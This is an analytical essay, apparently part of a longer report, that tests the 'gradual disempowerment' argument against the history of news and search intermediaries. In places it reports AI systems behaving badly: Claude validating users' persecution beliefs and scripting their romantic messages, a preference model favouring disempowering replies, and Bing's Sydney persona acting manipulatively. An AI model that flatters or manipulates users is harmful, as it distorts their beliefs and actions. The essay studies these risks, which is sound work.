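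*From the Dial to the Aisle* (Pienkny, 2025) reports that the number of talk stations grew from 127 to 633 in the ten years after repeal. To estimate the political effects, Pienkny compared counties by how much talk radio their areas already had in 1980, since those with little had the most room for new shows. The quarter of counties with the most predicted growth moved 4.1 percentage points further towards the Republicans in presidential elections than the quarter with the least. Voting in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1987.

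This estimates the effect of talk radio, and repeal was only one cause of talk radio's growth. Cheap satellite distribution would have helped most in the same counties. Those counties also had a larger rise in deaths from suicide, alcohol and drugs. Pienkny attributes this partly to talk radio, but it could be a sign that the counties were changing in other ways. Amarasinghe and Raschky (2024) found that the show of Rush Limbaugh, the most popular conservative host, strengthened listeners' existing beliefs and increased polarisation without changing which policies they preferred.

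The legal basis for the doctrine remains, even though the doctrine has ended. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Red Lion Should Be Overturned by Legal Challenge or Congressional Action* (a post from October 2026) criticises the public interest standard for letting the FCC regulate what stations say. The FCC's power over licences still worries broadcasters. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) reports that on 25 November a federal judge temporarily blocked the FCC from reviewing the licences of ABC's stations years ahead of schedule. The judge found that ABC would probably succeed in its claim that the review was retaliation for its speech.

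### A target that the law can reach

One explanation for success is that the law had a single, specific target. AP had written its exclusion of competitors into its by-laws, so a court could strike down those by-laws. The right to delisting and the Dutch order each required one company to take a specific action.

Spain's levy had a clear target too, but Google escaped it by closing Google News there, and Meta escaped Canada's law by blocking news. A countermeasure also needs a target that would lose a lot by withdrawing. AP's whole business was supplying newspapers, and Google was never likely to close its European search engine to avoid delisting requests. But this doesn't explain why the EU's choice screens failed, since Google kept operating in the EU and showed them.

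Wikipedia's editors are a counterexample of another kind, because they stopped the AI summaries without any law.

A single target can also make a countermeasure easier to abuse or undo. The FCC could reach every station through its licence, which is why presidents found the doctrine so useful, but it could also repeal the doctrine without Congress. The doctrine's supporters couldn't get the law they needed to keep it. After 1945, by contrast, AP's members needed a new law to escape the court's ruling, and they failed to get it. Countermeasures probably last longer when undoing them requires legislation.

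### Changing the default or adding an option

No law or court order in the table moved everyone to a new default, so the best evidence on changing defaults comes from the search engine experiment. When the researchers switched some Google users' default to Bing, many stayed with it, but making people choose a search engine had little effect.

The main counterexample is Russia, where users had to pick Yandex themselves. Most of them already knew it, so familiarity may matter as much as the default.

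The X experiment suggested that a new default may also come too late to undo the old one's effects, because people keep following the accounts they started following before the change.

### Leaving alone or together

Two cases suggest that collective action works better than acting alone. Axel Springer gave in within two weeks when it withheld its excerpts on its own, while Wikipedia's editors objected together and won within a month.

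But leaving together helps news outlets only if the intermediary needs them, and it may not need them even as a group. Meta seems to have lost very little by blocking every news outlet in Canada.

People can also succeed alone. Each person who asked Google to delist a link had a legal right to a decision, whether or not anyone else asked.

### Acting before people depend on the intermediary

Several countermeasures seem to have failed because they came after people had formed habits. The EU's choice screens reached people who had used Google for years, and the Fairness Doctrine's supporters found the rule much harder to restore once talk radio had listeners to defend it. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, objected while the AI summaries were still being tested.

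The AP order shows that a late countermeasure can work, since it came 45 years after AP's members set up the corporation that kept their rivals out. The rejected newspapers already wanted to join, so they didn't have to change their habits. Acting early isn't always enough. Britain imposed its order two years after Google introduced AI Overviews, but publishers had depended on Google's search results for much longer and feared losing visitors.

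The explanation that best fits the table combines parts of the others. Countermeasures have tended to work when the intermediary couldn't withdraw without significant loss, and when the people they were meant to help already wanted the result and could benefit without waiting for others to act. This fits the AP order, Russia's choice screen and the right to delisting well. It fits the Dutch order less well, because nobody has shown how many users want the feed it protects.

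This explanation comes from the cases it explains, so it needs to be tested on new ones. The British order could provide that test. Google is unlikely to leave Britain, and many publishers want more control, but each gains little by opting out alone. If the explanation is right, few will opt out unless they can coordinate or Google has to pay them.

Sixteen cases are too few to separate explanations that overlap this much, and the cases aren't independent. Google was a target in nine of them, and Canada's law followed Australia's. Nearly all the rest come from the United States and Europe, where courts publish their reasoning and researchers can often get data. Countermeasures that companies defeated before anyone measured them are probably missing, so the real failure rate may be higher than the table suggests.

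## Does the sequence support the case for gradual disempowerment?

The history of news and search supports parts of the gradual disempowerment argument, but it barely tests the most important part. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence when social systems stop needing them. Every intermediary from the Associated Press (AP) to Facebook needed many people, and this has only begun to change since AI started writing answers and notes.

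The table compares their six claims with the cases:

| Claim | Best support | Main difficulty | Does it hold here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social systems broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees it | AP's members kept its news from rival papers for decades | Readers never had much say | Yes |
| Deliberate action and the need for people keep systems serving them | A court opened AP, and Facebook changed its ranking when users posted less | Many contributors had no leverage | Partly |
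| Both weaken when systems need people less | X's own AI writes most displayed Community Notes | Ranking systems still needed people | Hardly tested |
| AI pursues harmful rewards more effectively | Engagement ranking favoured hostile comments | Facebook could change the weights | Yes |
| Problems in one system spread to others | Facebook won concessions from Australia by blocking news | Courts and regulators also restrained companies | Partly |
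| People end up unable to influence outcomes | None | Some losses were temporary | No |

### Editors who never represented the public

Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want, and they accept that today's systems do this incompletely. A newspaper that needs its readers' money may give them much of what they want even if its editor doesn't care about them. So readers may have lost something when software replaced wire editors, whether or not those editors represented the public.

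This reply makes the loss harder to prove, because it requires evidence that people got less of what they wanted after software took over selection. The cases differ on this. Readers left web directories for search engines by choice, so they probably gained. Facebook users complained that their feeds got worse after the 2018 ranking change. Google's AI Overviews made no measurable difference to searchers' satisfaction, though websites lost visitors.

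The cases also suggest that being needed protects people less than the argument implies. AP could do without almost any one of its contributors, and few searchers know that Google learns from their clicks. If these people had little influence, they have less to lose when a system no longer depends on them. They did have some protection as a group, because no intermediary could keep operating if it drove all its contributors away at once.

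### Competition, volume and convenience

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force automation, and Meta's imitation of TikTok fits this well. But the web directories struggled mainly with the number of websites, and Facebook automated its Trending list to serve more users and avoid accusations of bias.

A company with few serious competitors can therefore have good reasons to automate. The problem is harder to solve than if competition were the only cause, because an agreement between rivals to keep people in charge would leave the other reasons in place.

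Wikipedia's ban on AI-written articles tests what happens to organizations that refuse to replace human writers with AI. It's too early to know the result. Wikipedia is losing visits, but partly to AI answers that use its text, and it has no shareholders who could force its editors to lift the ban.

Another part of the argument is that people will adopt AI because it helps each of them individually, even if the combined effect is bad. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested a small version of this in simulations with a user, an AI assistant and a bystander. The share of generated settings in which the assistant's help disempowered the bystander ranged from 27%, when the assistant tried to maximise the user's empowerment, to 96%, when it tried to infer the user's goal. More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

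AI Overviews are structured much like the simulation, with the searcher as the user and the website as the bystander. But unlike the simulated bystander, real publishers can sue, lobby or withdraw their pages. Google also shows overviews by default, so searchers didn't choose them. Facebook likewise kept its News Feed despite the protest in 2006. Companies' decisions about defaults explain these two changes better than users' desire for convenience does.

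### Rewards that favour the wrong response

Engagement ranking is good evidence that software can optimize for a harmful reward more effectively than people can. Newspaper editors also ran sensational stories, but they couldn't predict how each reader would react to each item. Facebook's software could, and its 2018 weights counted hostile comments as much as kind ones. Staff could still correct the system by lowering the weights, though mostly when this didn't reduce engagement much.

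Chatbots may have a similar problem if companies train them to win users' immediate approval. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

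They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate
- their value judgements don't reflect their own values
- their actions don't fit those values.

Losing a skill isn't disempowerment by itself. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where they want.

A single conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one point of a human's, which is a fairly lenient test on such a short scale.

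| What the ratings found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable | about 0.3% |

In some of the worst conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that a conspiracy was persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

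The severe cases are rare, but the researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Users also approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential at a higher rate than average. Facebook had a similar problem, in that the responses it could easily count were a poor guide to what was good for people. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

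Among conversations that users sent feedback on, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. The kind of person who sends feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

The study has no human baseline. Friends also confirm people's suspicions and tell them what to text, and newspapers also mislead their readers, so we can't tell whether Claude made its users' beliefs more or less accurate overall. The study also measures something different from gradual disempowerment. A population could hold accurate beliefs and act on its own values while having no influence over its government. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two could be linked if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone. If the human members of those teams had lost touch with their own values,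 more and more important work would stop reflecting what people want. The conversations don't show whether this is happening.

### From human links and posts to machine culture

The history differs from the argument most importantly in that ranking systems continued to depend on human work. PageRank relied on links people made, Google's later systems relied on clicks, and Facebook relied on posts. People still made almost all the content, even though software determined which of it they saw.

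Kulveit and colleagues reply that they would expect this. They argue that earlier technologies changed how culture spread but left people "indispensable", and that AI is the first that could replace human thinking in every part of the process. If they are right, evidence from the decades before AI answers can neither refute nor confirm their argument, because the condition that is supposed to cause disempowerment was missing.

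Research on "machine culture" treats culture as an evolving system in which people produce variants, pass them on and select among them. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Brinkmann and colleagues that extends this approach to machines that generate, transmit and select cultural variants. Wire services mechanised only transmission. Feeds and search engines also took over much of the selection, and language models now generate variants too.

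*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a loop in which people's choices become training data for AI models, whose output influences people's later preferences. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) warns that as people come to depend on AI, it may increasingly mediate the creation, transmission and selection of culture together. But *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that people also select among AI systems, so their preferences influence how those systems evolve. People who choose between chatbots have this influence directly, while those who use Google's default have less of it.

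An early example of the loop came from Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, which in early 2023 sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the character became part of later models' training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. People spread the character because they found it interesting, but in future an AI system that reads the web for its user could spread such material too.

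Not everyone thinks AI differs so much from earlier technologies. *Technohybridism* also cites a 2025 paper by Farrell and colleagues, who see large models as cultural and social technologies comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. On that view, AI answers could be one more way of organising what people know. The two views lead to different predictions about how much human material AI systems will need.

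AI text is growing quickly, though human material isn't disappearing so far. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from a public web archive and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

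PageRank measures how central a website is to the web's network of links. On the most central sites, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. The two least central groups accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth, although they hold 70.5% of all pages.

People probably read central sites more, so AI may have written or edited less of what they read than the 24% suggests. But Google's AI Overviews spread their citations more widely than the first page of search results does, so they could bring text from little-known sites to many readers. Visokay and colleagues also count a person's article polished by AI the same as one AI wrote alone. Their figures show that AI is a growing part of the supply, but not that people have stopped contributing.

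Old intermediaries have also mostly survived. Newspapers still employ editors, and Google's AI answers rely on its search systems. Kulveit and colleagues would call this compatible with relative disempowerment, which they compare to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Those cultures have better tools and wider distribution than ever but are marginal within modern states. Wikipedia could follow a similar path if its editors keep improving articles whose content people increasingly see only through AI.

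### Influence over the rules

Intermediaries have often influenced the laws meant to restrain them. Facebook won concessions in Australia by blocking news, and talk radio hosts campaigned against the return of the Fairness Doctrine. But these efforts don't always succeed, as when AP's members sought an exemption from antitrust law.

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of the tobacco industry, which spent money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. But the Fairness Doctrine hurt the same industry by getting opponents of smoking on the air. The links between social systems can therefore help people as well as harm them, and Kulveit and colleagues don't explain why the harm must eventually outweigh the help.

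The history better supports a related warning from Kulveit and colleagues that using one system to correct another may just move the problem, because people then depend on the correcting system. Russia's choice screen left users more exposed to their government, and the Fairness Doctrine left American stations more exposed to presidents.

Payments can create dependence too, as Australian publishers discovered when Meta refused to renew its deals. People who lived on redistributed AI profits could be in a similar position.

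### Power for AI or power for its owners

People set the rules in almost every case so far. AP's publishers wrote its by-laws, Facebook's staff chose the weights, and X decides how its AI note writers work. This looks like power passing from some people to others through software.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson objects to the whole argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He thinks the argument's most convincing versions either need misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what people want, or end with power concentrated among a few people. He argues that even if human labour becomes worthless, people will own the companies and machines and can have AI invest for them. They will therefore have money to spend, and their choices as consumers will continue to steer culture. He considers a catastrophe caused by either extreme concentration of power or misaligned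 AI about ten times as likely as all humans losing power despite aligned AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments that culture produces consumers' preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence what people want to buy. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts whose owners have little money but influence some of the richest people in the world. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI systems that produced the culture.

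The experiment on X gives Kulveit's side some support, because the ranked feed changed which accounts people chose to follow. But X's owners and staff control that ranking, which supports Davidson. Still, human ownership offers users little reassurance if the owners mainly want engagement.

Kulveit also doubts that formal control will continue to give real power. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say over it. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly and gradually. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I after a civil war, French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI, and later kings had good reason to give way peacefully. On this reading, the way kings lost power is closer to a violent takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

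Kulveit also argues that the person in charge of a large organisation is often closer to its servant than its master. Mark Zuckerberg's reluctance to give up engagement could fit that description, but in 2018 he had accepted that people might spend less time on Facebook, so he seems to have been making real choices under commercial pressure.

The history therefore fits a version of the argument that Davidson finds more convincing. Markets and automation could gradually disempower most people while those who own and control AI keep their power, even if no one sets out to seize power. This would still be a serious loss for most people, and the disempowerment might go further. But the evidence from news and search doesn't show owners losing control to their own systems.

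### Whether people notice and resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating society as passive. In these scenarios, he argues, each change reinforces the next and almost nothing resists. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He also expects countries to diverge, because their laws and institutions differ. His "social singularity" is a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough, and it may happen before the breakthrough does.

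The actions of Wikipedia's editors, the publishers who lobbied for the British order and the Dutch campaigners who sued Meta all support his argument, as do the differences between countries. Canadians can't see news on Facebook, while Dutch users can keep a feed that isn't based on profiling. Google gave publishers worldwide an opt-out switch after Britain required one, so resistance in one country can help people elsewhere.

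Resistance depends on people noticing a change, however, and selection is hard to notice because readers can't see the articles that a feed leaves out. Few participants noticed when researchers hid AI Overviews, and most Canadians didn't know that Meta had blocked news. The textile workers could see the machines that threatened their jobs, so Jedlička's mechanisms may work better against job losses than against changes to what people read.

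Path dependence, one of Jedlička's own mechanisms, also supports the argument he criticises. Earlier decisions limit later ones, which can preserve a loss of control as easily as it can divert a trend. The lasting influence of X's ranking may be an example. Jedlička accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He also warns against survivorship bias, since past societies' escapes from technological traps don't guarantee another.

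Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They think people may fail to coordinate because the pressures affect several systems at once, so a government that tries to protect people from companies may itself be under the companies' influence. They also propose countermeasures, including mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that would represent people's interests. They admit that the more these measures cost, the more reason companies would have to evade them.

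Davidson argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that aligned AI could help. But a slow loss of control is easier to correct only if courts and regulators act faster than control is lost, and news and search give reasons for caution about that. Almost two decades passed between Google's exclusive deal with Apple and the ruling against its search monopoly, and AI Overviews already reached billions of people by the time Britain acted.

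The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists four reasons why someone might not consider the problem pressing:

- Advanced AI may help people solve it, if they avoid the other risks.
- It may be very unlikely to lead to an existential catastrophe.
- There may be no good solutions.
- A future in which people have less control may be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives.

The organisation is very uncertain how likely these scenarios are, but it thinks more people should study them. News and search offer some evidence on whether AI will help and whether solutions exist. AI has made new countermeasures possible, such as the browser extension that moves hostile posts down a feed. But companies can use the same tools, and X now has far more capacity to write notes than any volunteer. Some countermeasures have worked, so the argument that nothing can be done is weak.

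The other two reasons need different evidence, because a history of intermediaries can't settle whether humanity would survive without influence or whether a benevolent AI would govern better than people do.

### Illustration, evidence and forecasts

The sequence is most useful as an illustration of how people can hand over decisions for ordinary commercial reasons, and why those decisions may be hard to take back. An illustration doesn't have to be typical, so it matters little that news and search are obvious choices for someone looking for gradual handovers.

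The sequence is limited as evidence partly because its cases are closely connected. Google and Meta appear repeatedly, and each new intermediary copied or replaced an earlier one. The cases can show that a mechanism exists, as the experiments on rankings and defaults do, but they can't show how often automation leads to a loss of influence. To find that out, researchers would need to choose industries that automated their decisions, such as share trading or lending, without first looking at who lost control.

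The sequence is even weaker as a basis for forecasts, because its earlier stages lacked the condition that is supposed to make AI different. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed content people make, how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex laws become. The estimates of AI text on the web begin to measure the first. If the share of pages with AI text kept rising at its recent rate, it would pass half in late 2029. But a count of pages doesn't measure what people read, or whether a person decided what each page should say.
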